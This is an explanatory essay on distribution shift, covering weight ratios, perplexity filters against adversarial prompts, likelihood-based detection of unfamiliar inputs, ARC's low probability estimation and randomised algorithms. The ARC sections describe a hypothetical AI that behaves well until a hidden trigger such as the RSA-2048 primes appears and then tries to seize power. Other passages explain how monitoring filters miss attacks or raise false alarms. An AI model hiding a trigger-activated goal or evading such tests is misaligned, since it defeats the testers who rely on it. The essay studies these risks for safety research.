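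Aaronson, Lee and Li use a ratio that measures how nearly invisible an event was in training. Take any kind of input that makes up at least a share ε of the inputs in use. Divide its probability in training by its probability in use. The weight ratio is the lowest value that this fraction can take:

ρ(ε) = lowest value of P_train(E) / P_use(E), over all events E with P_use(E) ≥ ε.

The ratio is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if some event of that size never occurs in training. In the web filter example, repetitive text makes up 5% of use and is 95 times rarer in training, so ρ(0.05) is at most about 0.01.

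The weight ratio would determine the excess bits if a learner's model matched the training data exactly and the alternative code matched the inputs in use. An input 95 times rarer in training than in use would then have log₂ 95, or about 6.6, excess bits. Real models do not just reproduce the frequencies in their training data, so they may assign such inputs far fewer excess bits, as language models do with new word sequences.

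The weight ratio also determines how much training data is enough. If a learned rule is wrong on a share ε of the inputs in use, it is wrong on at least a share ε × ρ(ε) of the training inputs. With enough training examples, some of these errors will almost certainly appear, so the learner can reject the rule. Aaronson and colleagues prove that the number of examples that suffices grows roughly in proportion to 1/(ε × ρ(ε)). A ratio of 0.01 therefore multiplies that number by slightly more than 100, and a ratio of 0 removes the guarantee.

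### Why many unfamiliar inputs do no harm

A weight ratio of 0 is common in practice and often harmless. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. It then receives a photograph with a yellow pixel there. No training photograph had one, so the ratio is 0, but nobody expects the classifier to fail because of it.

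Aaronson and colleagues explain this with sparsity. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of an input's n features. Suppose the true rule and the learned rule are both k-sparse. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, the learned rule is as reliable in use as in training, provided that the features either rule depends on have the same joint distribution in training and in use. There are at most 2k of these features, and all the others can change in any way. For example, a classifier keeps its accuracy if only the colour of an irrelevant pixel changes.

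The learner does not need to know in advance which features matter. The amount of training data that suffices grows with

(d + k log n)/ε,

where d measures the complexity of the rules that the learner considers for any k features. The number of available features matters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand to a million merely doubles the second term.

A learned rule can fail even when the features in the true rule stay the same. A network might learn to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs when the pixel is red, but to swap the answers when it is yellow. This rule fits every training photograph but is wrong about every photograph with a yellow pixel. The change in the pixel matters because the learned rule depends on it, even though the true rule does not.

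The two driving cases differ in a similar way. Whether a signal is lit affects what any driver should do, so a power cut changes a feature that the true rule depends on. In Tempe, the software's prediction of the woman's direction depended on whether it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, although her actual direction did not. Her unfamiliarity should have been harmless, but the software's reliance on its own labels made it dangerous.

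Sparsity may also explain the census results. As Aaronson and colleagues let the model use more columns, it began using some whose values differed more between California and Texas, and its accuracy in Texas fell. They treat this as an illustration, because they compared columns one at a time and did not know which ones the true rule uses. The theorem requires the joint distribution of the relevant columns to match. Two columns could each have the same distribution in both states but be correlated differently, as when three rare faults that were once independent begin to occur together.

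A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the learner can represent the true rule. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version without this assumption. If the weight ratio for the relevant features is at least r, the error in use is at most

(opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the class, and λ is the lowest total that a single rule can achieve by adding its errors in training and in use. For an off-model pattern, λ can be large. If the best rule in the class is perfect in training but no better than chance in use, as can happen with parity on longer strings, λ is one half. The bound then allows an error of at least one half, even if the relevant features have exactly the same distribution in training and in use.

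## Monitors and safety tests that assume an input distribution

A monitor checks each input before a model acts on it, and a safety test checks the model before people use it. Both rely on an assumption about which inputs are normal. For example, a perplexity filter blocks a request if a language model assigns the request too low a probability. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token, so a text that averages 5 bits per token has a perplexity of 32.

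### False alarms from perplexity filters

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two versions of this filter. One averages the surprisal over the whole request. The other divides the request into ten-token windows and blocks the request if any window's surprisal is too high. Some attacks on language models contain strings of gibberish, and both versions caught nearly all the attacks in the main test.

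Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so every unaltered AdvBench request could pass. They then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chatbots. The table shows the percentage of these instructions that each filter wrongly blocked when each of five language models supplied the probabilities.

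| Language model | Whole request | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues round the windowed average to one request in ten and call that rate untenable for a filter that discards what it flags. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the filter caught every attack, it would still block about 890 ordinary requests for each attack. Jain and colleagues consider the filter more useful as a first step that sends suspicious requests on to other checks.

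Many of these false alarms probably come from how the thresholds were chosen. If AlpacaEval's prompts had the same distribution as AdvBench's, a new prompt would score above the highest of 100 earlier scores only about 1% of the time. The actual rates were 2.5% to 16.2%, so the filters were partly detecting that people ask chatbots for things AdvBench doesn't contain.

The models in this test had six or seven billion parameters and date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current filters. A better language model gives most ordinary text a higher probability, but it also lowers the scores that set the threshold, so false alarms may not become rarer. Google DeepMind later tested a perplexity filter, among other defences, for its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a secure system needs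 protection at every layer, from the model to the hardware.

Harmless text can score as improbable because it contains unpredictable information. Suppose a web address ends with an identifier of 11 characters, each picked at random from 64. No model can encode it in fewer than 66 bits on average. If the identifier takes six tokens and the prose around it needs 4 bits per token, a ten-token window that contains the identifier averages 8.2 bits per token. Over a request of 200 tokens, the same identifier raises the average only from 4 to 4.2. A filter that averages over short windows might therefore block the request, while one that averages over the whole request lets it through. Long numbers in a mathematics problem and invented names in code can have the same effect.

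Like a randomly generated access key, the identifier is not off-model. A perplexity filter can't detect this because it doesn't compare the model with a real alternative code. Setting a threshold of T bits per token amounts to comparing the model with a code that uses exactly T bits for every token. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a code that gives every token a codeword of the same length needs about 15 bits per token. If the threshold is lower, no such code exists, and the limit of 2⁻ᵈ on false alarms does not apply.

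### Images that score as too probable

An abnormal input can also have low surprisal. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) describes a well-known finding by Nalisnick and co-authors about models that assign probabilities to images. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. Models trained on pictures of clothes likewise gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothes. In both pairs, the simpler images were more probable whichever set the model was trained on.

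*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) compared the probabilities that a single model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to many collections of images. Images of one constant colour had the highest probabilities, followed by three collections of grey-scale images with mostly empty backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest.

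In a second experiment, they started with random noise and replaced each block of pixels with its average colour. As they increased the width of the blocks from 1 pixel to 32, the full width of the image, the probability rose steadily. They also compressed the images with ordinary formats such as PNG. With every format, the correlation between an image's compressed size and the logarithm of its probability under models trained on CIFAR-10 was below −0.9. A monitor that used only file size would have done about as well as one that used the model.

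### The entropy argument

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the finding by dividing the average surprisal into two parts. Let P be the model and Q the source of the new inputs. The average surprisal of those inputs under P is

H(Q) + D(Q‖P),

where H(Q), the entropy of Q, is the average surprisal the inputs would have under their own distribution. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits that come from using the wrong distribution. A simple source has a low entropy. If its entropy is low enough, the total stays below the average for the model's own training data, even with a large divergence and a perfect model.

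Suppose a model correctly describes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, for which the typical surprisal is 469 bits per 1,000 tosses. If the tosses come instead from a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, the average surprisal under the same model is only 184 bits. This is the sum of the second coin's entropy, 81 bits, and the 103 bits added by using the wrong model. The model therefore assigns typical strings from the second coin a far higher probability than typical strings from the coin it describes.

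The effect also holds for almost all individual pairs of strings. Suppose we draw one string from each coin. Let μ be the average gap between their surprisals, and let σ² be the sum of the variances of the two surprisals. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the outside string has the lower surprisal with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². Here μ is 285 and σ² is about 1,004, so the probability is at least 98.7%.

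Comparing against an alternative code largely removes the problem, because the entropy of the new inputs appears in both code lengths and cancels. If R is the distribution behind the alternative code, the average number of excess bits is D(Q‖P) − D(Q‖R), which is high when R describes the new inputs much better than P does.

The next table applies this to five strings of 1,000 tosses. The alternative code gives half its weight to a coin with an unknown bias and half to short programs that repeat a block.

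| String | Surprisal under the 90% model | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| Typical tosses of the 90% coin | 469 | About −6 |
| Typical tosses of the 99% coin | 184 | About 97 |
| Heads every time | 152 | About 145 |
| Nine heads and a tail, repeated | 469 | Over 400 |
| Typical tosses of a fair coin | 1,737 | About 730 |

A threshold for high surprisal would catch only the last string. That string has no pattern beyond its share of heads, so no program much shorter than 1,000 bits is likely to print it. The string of nine heads and a tail has a very short program, but its surprisal is exactly the typical value.

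Some researchers test for typicality by flagging any input whose surprisal is unusually high or unusually low. This test would catch the string of heads but miss the repeated block. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem make the same objection more generally, pointing out that an outside source's entropy and divergence can both differ from the usual values and still add up to the usual total.

Other researchers have blamed the models, arguing either that image models mostly learn local features that all images share, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, or that they fit the training data poorly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. If two collections of images do not overlap, a perfect model of one would assign zero probability to the other, and the models in these experiments do not do this. They also did not measure how much each term contributes, because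 entropy is very hard to estimate for data as complex as images. The entropy argument proves that a perfect model could produce the paradox, but not that entropy is the main cause in any particular model.

### Subtracting a compressor's code length

Serrà and colleagues correct the surprisal by subtracting the length L(x) of the image after compression:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

This is the number of excess bits, with the image compressor as the alternative code. The reported figure is an average over the 3,072 colour values in each image, so a difference of 0.1 is about 307 bits for the whole image.

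The table shows how well each score separates a new collection from the CIFAR-10 training images. Each figure is the probability that a random image from the new collection scores higher than a random training image, so a perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Glow and PixelCNN++ are two kinds of image model.

| New collection | Glow, surprisal | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, surprisal | PixelCNN++, corrected |
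|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

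The correction reverses the result for simple images. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain everyday photographs of other objects, and with PixelCNN++ it makes the TinyImageNet result slightly worse. These are failures for a detector that should recognise every new source. But a model of animals and vehicles may encode photographs of other objects so well that a general compressor could do little better. Those photographs would then be new to the model but not off-model.

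Random noise, by contrast, gets a perfect score although it contains no pattern. A trained model expects neighbouring pixels to be similar, so it can need more bits for noise than a format that stores each value directly. A tester who wants to find structured inputs therefore also has to check that L(x) itself is small, as with the fair coin in the earlier table.

The tester still needs a threshold. Serrà and colleagues suggest either flagging every image with a positive score or setting the threshold from the scores of the training images. The second method has the same weakness as Jain and colleagues' filters, since it fixes the false-alarm rate only for inputs that resemble those used to set the threshold.

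### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Developers need safety tests to predict what a model will do with inputs that nobody has tried, but a run of tests without a failure rules out only fairly high failure rates. Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, points out that after 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can't tell whether the true rate of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion.

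The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes to estimate such rates without finding a single failure. The center (ARC), a nonprofit where Matolcsi used to work, calls this low probability estimation. The setup has a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a detector C that outputs 1 if the model's action would be catastrophic. The task is to estimate

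the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D,

even if this is far too small to measure by random testing.

Small failure rates matter because a distribution shift can make a rare failure much more common, as Hilton (2025) points out in the talk *Low probability estimation*. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how knowing a model's structure could help. If the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this directly, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities. The calculation depends on independence, which fails when rare properties tend to occur together.

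### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods of estimating the probability that a language model's most likely next token is a particular target token. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarises the work. The models were small, with one, two or four layers. For each of eight input distributions, Wu and Hilton chose 256 targets whose true probabilities, measured with a very large number of samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs of the model, so random testing would usually find no cases, even for the most common targets.

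Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. One of the eight distributions consisted of random hexadecimal characters, each with sixteen possible values. Suppose the event occurs exactly when five of these characters have particular values. Its probability is 1/16⁵, or about one in a million. If the tester makes each of the five values come up half the time, the event occurs in about 1 of 32 samples. Each occurrence is given a weight of (1/8)⁵, because each value is an eighth as likely under the original distribution. The estimated probability is still 1/32 × 1/32,768 = 1/16⁵ on average, but 65,000 samples now contain about 2,000 occurrences, whereas the same number from the original distribution would probably contain none.

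Wu and Hilton did not know in advance which tokens mattered. One of their methods estimates how much each input token raises the target's score and makes helpful tokens more common, but it treats the positions as independent. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high target score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

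Activation extrapolation uses values computed inside the model. Wu and Hilton's simplest version records the gap between the target's score and the highest score, fits a normal distribution to it, and calculates how often the target should score highest. A more elaborate version splits each recorded internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones.

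Both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of activation extrapolation. The more elaborate extrapolation did better than the bell-curve method, which barely beat giving the same answer for every target. The results varied considerably between input distributions. The setting was also narrow, since input tokens were independent of each other and each event involved a single output token. A harmful plan would usually take many tokens and several actions.

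ARC still prefers extrapolation as a research direction, because importance sampling works only if the search finds some inputs that cause the event. Its example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But if the outputs behave like random strings, the probability of any particular one is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, and an estimator can give this probability without finding an example.

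A later method does better than sampling, although in an easier setting. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study simple networks with random parameters and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method summarises the distribution of activations in one layer by averages, variances and higher-order correlations, then calculates the same summary for the next layer, without running any inputs through the network.

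They defined a rare event as an output value above 3 and gave their method about as much computation as drawing 5,695 random samples takes. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which that many samples would have only about a 1% chance of including, the method's typical error was under 30%. It was still more accurate than all the other methods they tried at probabilities close to one in 57 million.

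The method's guarantees cover only untrained networks. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the parameters stopped being random as the network learned. They list trained networks and real-world input distributions as open problems, and ARC's intended use requires handling both.

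### When the test distribution leaves out the trigger

An estimate under D is reassuring only if D covers the inputs that occur in use. The weight ratio, computed with D in place of the training data, measures this coverage. If the ratio is at least one in a thousand for every event and the estimated failure rate is one in a trillion, the failure rate in use is at most one in a billion. If D leaves out an input that occurs in use, the ratio for that input is 0 and the estimate puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

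Matolcsi repeats an example of this problem from Paul Christiano, who leads ARC. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. An AI system could behave well until it sees those primes and then try to take power. It can check them with one multiplication, but finding them takes an enormous amount of computation. Its testers therefore cannot produce the trigger beforehand, and the system can wait until someone factors the number.

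If each prime has 1,024 bits, a random string of that length is one of the two with probability 2⁻¹⁰²³, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so a random search would almost certainly miss them. A perfectly accurate estimator would put the probability of a catastrophe near that figure. Matolcsi objects that training the system to reduce such a tiny number would probably not change its behaviour, because other errors in the estimate would hide any effect. Yet the chance that someone finds the primes while the system is in use might be 1 in 100. An alternative code that reserves this much probability for the primes gives them about 1,016 excess bits over the test distribution.

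The prime factors of RSA-2048 are regular inputs in one sense, because a short program that contains the number could find them by trying every possible divisor. But no computer could finish the search, so a fast alternative code can't use this regularity any better than it can use that of a pseudorandom string without the seed. The tester needs to learn about the trigger some other way.

### ARC's replies

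ARC's first reply is to make D wide enough to give every possible input some probability. Testers could, for example, add noise to the training data or draw inputs from a team that invents difficult ones. The uniform distribution over all inputs includes the RSA-2048 primes, but only with the negligible probability calculated above, and almost all its other inputs are unrealistic. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* concedes that wider distributions will not detect every deceptive system, and mentions a cryptographic puzzle as a trigger that testers may be unable to produce.

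*Competing with sampling* suggests answering the RSA-2048 example more directly, by allowing distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. A tester could define D as "the prime factors of RSA-2048" without knowing them. The trigger would then have probability 1 under D, and an estimator that does not need samples might detect the catastrophe. This would be an advantage over ordinary testing, but the tester would have to think of RSA-2048 first, and a system could use any of countless other puzzles.

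ARC hopes to build what it calls mechanistic estimators, which work from the structure of the model and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a model takes strings of n bits as input and outputs 1 on all hundred inputs in a test. A sampling method would estimate its average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator that has no other information about the model, and starts from an estimate of 0, would count only those hundred inputs and estimate 100/2ⁿ. To reach 1, it would need an explanation of why the model always outputs 1.

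ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can always match the accuracy of random sampling in the same computing time. The match only has to hold on average over random contexts, since accuracy in every context would be "too much to ask for". The conjecture therefore gives no guarantee for a context chosen to defeat the estimator.

The conjecture also assumes that the inputs are random bits. ARC replies that a generative model can turn random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, and that the estimator can treat this generator as part of the system under test. The same problem then arises for the generator, which has its own hypothesis class. If the generator almost never produces sorted lists or repeated blocks, the estimate will give almost no weight to what the model does with them.

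A more ambitious reply is that the estimator only has to understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does. If the system has learned that a certain trigger will probably appear, the estimate should reflect that. ARC's example is a system that fails whenever its input satisfies all 100 conditions of a logical formula, where a random input satisfies each condition with probability 7/8. For a randomly chosen formula, (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 630,000, is a sensible estimate of the failure rate, even if nobody can find an input that satisfies the formula. But if training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, that estimate could be far too low. ARC therefore wants to build the estimator alongside the model, so that it includes all the information the training process used to select the model's parameters.

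Matolcsi finds this standard hard to interpret. A model may contain no information about how often users will accidentally trigger some strange behaviour, so an estimator that matches the model's knowledge would not give a useful rate for such failures. A scheming system might hold a definite belief about when its trigger will appear, but extracting that belief is a different problem, and a method that averages over many inputs has no obvious way to do it. Matolcsi also doubts that the estimates can become reliable. His example is estimating how likely ChatGPT is to end its reply with a particular threat when given ten random dictionary words. The reply could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities.

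Matolcsi is more hopeful about using the estimates only as a training signal. One system would search for distributions with a high estimated rate of failure, and developers would train the model to lower that rate. This could work even if the estimates were not accurate probabilities, as long as training could not lower them without making the model safer. The search would also have to find a distribution that includes the trigger, so the RSA-2048 problem remains.

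### ARC's position in 2026

Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives a newer answer in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), which he describes as his own view, not ARC's. He separates the model from the source of its inputs. Training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to deceive them, so testers should not judge it from samples of its behaviour. The source of the inputs has not been optimised in this way, apart from deliberately corrupted data, so testers can learn from samples what people ask for and use the mechanistic method only for the model.

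This requires a prior assumption about the source. In Winer's simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown average. The tester estimates the average from samples and then calculates how the model behaves over the whole curve. If the model fails whenever an input is more than six standard deviations above the true average, the failure rate is about one in a billion. With 1,000 samples, the error in the estimated average typically changes the calculated rate by about 20%. Random testing with the same number of samples would almost certainly find no failure.

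But suppose one input in 10,000 comes from a faulty sensor that always gives a reading seven standard deviations above the average. The true failure rate is then about 100,000 times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no faulty reading, so the tester would probably see nothing wrong. The tester's hypothesis class contains only bell curves, so it doesn't include this fault. Winer also considers much richer classes, including distributions that a generative model can produce, but every such class leaves something out. He writes that ARC has spent very little time on real input distributions, although it now sees them as definite technical questions.

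ARC mainly hopes to handle triggers like RSA-2048 by following the model's training and recording each piece of structure as the model acquires it. Winer argues that the estimator would then have access to every fact the model could use in a harmful plan, including facts that people do not know. If this works, the estimator might find the part of the model that checks for the primes, so the testers would not have to guess the trigger. The estimator would still need a reason to give the trigger more than a negligible probability. Winer acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate.

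In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announces his return as executive director and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining models trained on real-world data and separating what testers learn about the environment from what they work out about the model. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

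## Randomising, widening the model and hedging

Developers cannot list every off-model input in advance, but they can limit the harm such inputs do. One way is to have the program make some of its choices at random, so that no fixed pattern in the input lines up with them.

### Random pivots

Suppose Quicksort picks each pivot at random from the items in a group instead of taking the first. For any two items, let k be the number of items from one to the other in sorted order, counting both. Quicksort compares the two only if one of them is the first of these k items to become a pivot. If an item between them becomes a pivot first, the two go into different groups and are never compared. Each of the k items is equally likely to be the first pivot, so the probability of a comparison is 2/k. Quicksort therefore always compares neighbours in sorted order, but it compares the smallest and largest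 of 1,000 items in only one run in 500 on average.

Adding up 2/k for every pair gives about 11,000 comparisons for 1,000 items, the same as the average for lists in random order. The calculation doesn't depend on the list's original order, so a sorted list needs no more comparisons on average than any other. Slow runs remain possible, but the maximum of 499,500 comparisons requires every pivot to be the smallest or largest item left, which has a probability of about 2 to the power minus 7,530.

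With random pivots, the sorted list still has 8,528 excess bits under the random-order model. The pivots only stop the model's error from slowing the sort, and they don't do so for every regular list. If all 1,000 items are equal and Quicksort groups ties with larger items, each pivot leaves all the other items in one group, and the total is again 499,500 comparisons. Programmers fix this by adding a third group for ties.

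Most computers use pseudorandom numbers for choices like these. Finzi and colleagues explain that a secure generator is good enough because no fast test can tell its output from true randomness. If Quicksort ran noticeably slower with the generator's output, timing it would be such a test. The inputs must not depend on the generator's state, however. A commenter on *Can noise have power?*, a 2014 forum post, recalls a rock-paper-scissors contest for programs in which one entry worked out the state of the random number generator and used it to beat its opponent's next throw.

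### Yudkowsky, Aaronson and Steinhardt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that adding randomness to a method helps only against an opponent who could otherwise predict the method's choices. His example is a method that combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. The method follows the side with more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

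Whenever the method makes a mistake, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes the total is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. If the best expert has made m mistakes, that expert alone still has a weight of 2⁻ᵐ, so the total cannot be lower than this. It follows that

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n).

A randomised version chooses each side with a probability equal to its share of the weight. Its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n, where m is the number of mistakes the best expert makes and n is the number of experts. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the limit is about 58 mistakes for the fixed method and 33 expected mistakes for the randomised one.

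Yudkowsky traces the improvement to an assumption about the worst case. The first limit allows for an opponent who picks each outcome knowing what the method will do, while the second assumes the opponent can't see the random bits. If the opponent gets a copy of the bits, the advantage disappears. He expects the fixed method to do better in ordinary settings, where nobody is trying to defeat it. For instance, if 70% of the cards in a shuffled deck are blue, always betting on blue wins 70% of the time, but betting on blue at random 70% of the time wins only 58%.

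The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in comments that *Can noise have power?* reprints. He agreed that randomness cannot help once the distribution of inputs is fixed, because a randomised program is a weighted collection of deterministic ones, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. But programmers often don't know the distribution. In his example, a string of n bits contains either n/3 or 2n/3 ones, and the program must decide which. A deterministic program may need to read 2n/3 + 1 bits to be certain, whereas a random sample of 101 bits gives the wrong answer less than once in 1,000 tries, however long the string is.

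Regular strings show why the sample should be random. A program that always reads the first 101 bits is wrong about a string of a million 0s followed by two million 1s. Reading at regular intervals works for that string but can fail on others. In the string 011011011..., a program that reads every third bit, starting with the first, reads only 0s.

Yudkowsky answered that real environments contain structure and that programmers should use it. He argued that an environment too regular to treat as random is probably regular enough to be worth modelling, though he accepted that modelling it may take more computing power than it saves. Aaronson replied that a programmer usually has "only the foggiest idea" of what a typical input will be and still needs the program to work.

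Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, mostly agreed with Aaronson and added an argument from software design. Programmers build large systems from modules that they can reuse without knowing the details. A module that sorts every list quickly is easy to reuse. If it is quick only for lists from a certain distribution, nobody can tell from a single list whether that condition holds. If a billing program calls a reporting module that calls the sorting module, the author of the billing program has to consider the distribution of lists too. Steinhardt also pointed out that randomness can help against an opponent who isn't superintelligent, such as anyone who is better than you at rock-paper-scissors.

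The software argument is a good reason not to rely on a distribution of inputs, but avoiding that reliance does not always require randomness. Merge sort, which sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, is deterministic and needs at most 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 items in any order. This is fewer than random pivots need on average, although the usual version of merge sort takes extra memory. Merge sort fits well with the view of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, quoted by Yudkowsky, that every randomised method has a better non-randomised alternative that "requires more thought".

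Much of the dispute is about how much the source of the inputs can know. Another commenter on *Can noise have power?* lists six ways to combine averages and worst cases over inputs and random numbers. For Quicksort with 1,000 different items, they give:

| How the list and pivots arise | Expected comparisons |
|---|---|
| Random list, random pivots | 11,000 |
| Worst list for someone who cannot see the random pivots | 11,000 |
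| Worst list for someone who can see the random pivots | 499,500 |
| Random list, worst pivot positions for someone who cannot see the list | 11,000 |
| Random list, worst pivots for someone who can see the list | 499,500 |
| Worst list and worst pivots together | 499,500 |

The commenter says the first row is Yudkowsky's preferred measure and the second is Aaronson's. The two numbers are equal here, but without random pivots the second would be 499,500.

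### A test with the universal distribution

Yudkowsky wants programmers to use a distribution that contains structure. If they don't know what kind of structure to expect, the universal distribution is a natural choice. By Li and Vitányi's theorem, a program's average running time is then comparable to its worst. So a programmer who follows Yudkowsky's advice still cannot neglect the worst inputs, which supports Aaronson.

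But a deterministic program can meet this requirement. Suppose a programmer draws one random shuffle for lists of 1,000 items, writes it into the program, and applies it to every list before running an ordinary Quicksort that uses the first item as its pivot. For any list, the average over all shuffles is 11,000 comparisons. The average over both shuffles and lists is therefore also 11,000 when the lists come from the universal distribution. By Markov's inequality, at least half of the shuffles average no more than 22,000 comparisons on lists from that distribution.

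Li and Vitányi's theorem still holds for the new program, but is now very weak. The program's slowest lists are those that the shuffle puts into sorted order or a similar arrangement. For a typical shuffle, describing these lists takes thousands of bits, so the universal distribution gives them almost no weight.

So a programmer needs randomness only once if the inputs don't depend on the program. Yudkowsky is right that a deterministic program can handle such inputs, although the easiest way to find one is to choose it at random. An opponent who can read the program can still undo the shuffle and supply a list that makes it run slowly every time. The same may happen by accident if another program uses the same shuffle on the lists it sends. Making new random choices in each run prevents both problems.

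### Whether deterministic programs can always replace randomised ones

In complexity theory, the general form of this question is whether P equals BPP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time. BPP contains those that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third on every input. Repeating the program enough times and taking the majority answer makes the error probability as small as desired.

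Most researchers expect the two classes to be equal. Aaronson's explanation in the exchange with Yudkowsky was that good enough pseudorandom generators exist if certain problems really require exponentially large circuits. A program could then try every short seed and take the majority answer. Nobody had proved that P = BPP by early December 2026, but researchers and AI systems removed the randomness from several well-known algorithms that year:

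- In June, five researchers found a deterministic parallel algorithm for pairing the members of two groups when only some pairs are acceptable. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, explains that the comparable algorithms from the 1980s needed random bits.
- In October, OpenAI released a proof that randomness adds nothing for programs whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists it among the main results of that release, and Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that a computer-checked version followed. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls it one of the great conjectures of this kind "short of P=BPP".
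- In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a deterministic algorithm that finds the cheapest set of links to connect a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Only a randomised algorithm had been that fast. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas.

The last case bears on Jaynes's remark, because AI is making the extra thought cheaper.

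Another classic use of randomness is identity testing, where a program can try random values to check whether a formula such as (x + y)² − x² − 2xy − y² is zero for all x and y. If a formula of degree d is not always zero, choosing each variable's value at random from s values gives zero with probability at most d/s. For degree 10 and a million values, one trial misses a non-zero formula at most once in 100,000 times. No fixed, finite set of test values can detect every non-zero formula. The formula x(x − 1)(x − 2) is zero at 0, 1 and 2 but not in general, and a similar formula exists for any other finite list.

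In *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests means proving circuit lower bounds*, Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved that a deterministic program can test formulas in subexponential time if the permanent needs arithmetic circuits larger than any polynomial. The permanent is a sum of products of a matrix's entries. Anthropic proved such a lower bound in November 2026, so the deterministic test no longer rests on an unproved assumption. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound as 2 to the power Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω means "at least a constant times". Subexponential time can still be much longer than polynomial time, and according to Computational Complexity, the proof provides no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes.

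A proof that P = BPP would not help a learner predict a pattern its model rules out. A program that guesses at random gets half the symbols of an alternating string right, as the fair-coin learner does.

### Training on synthetic rules

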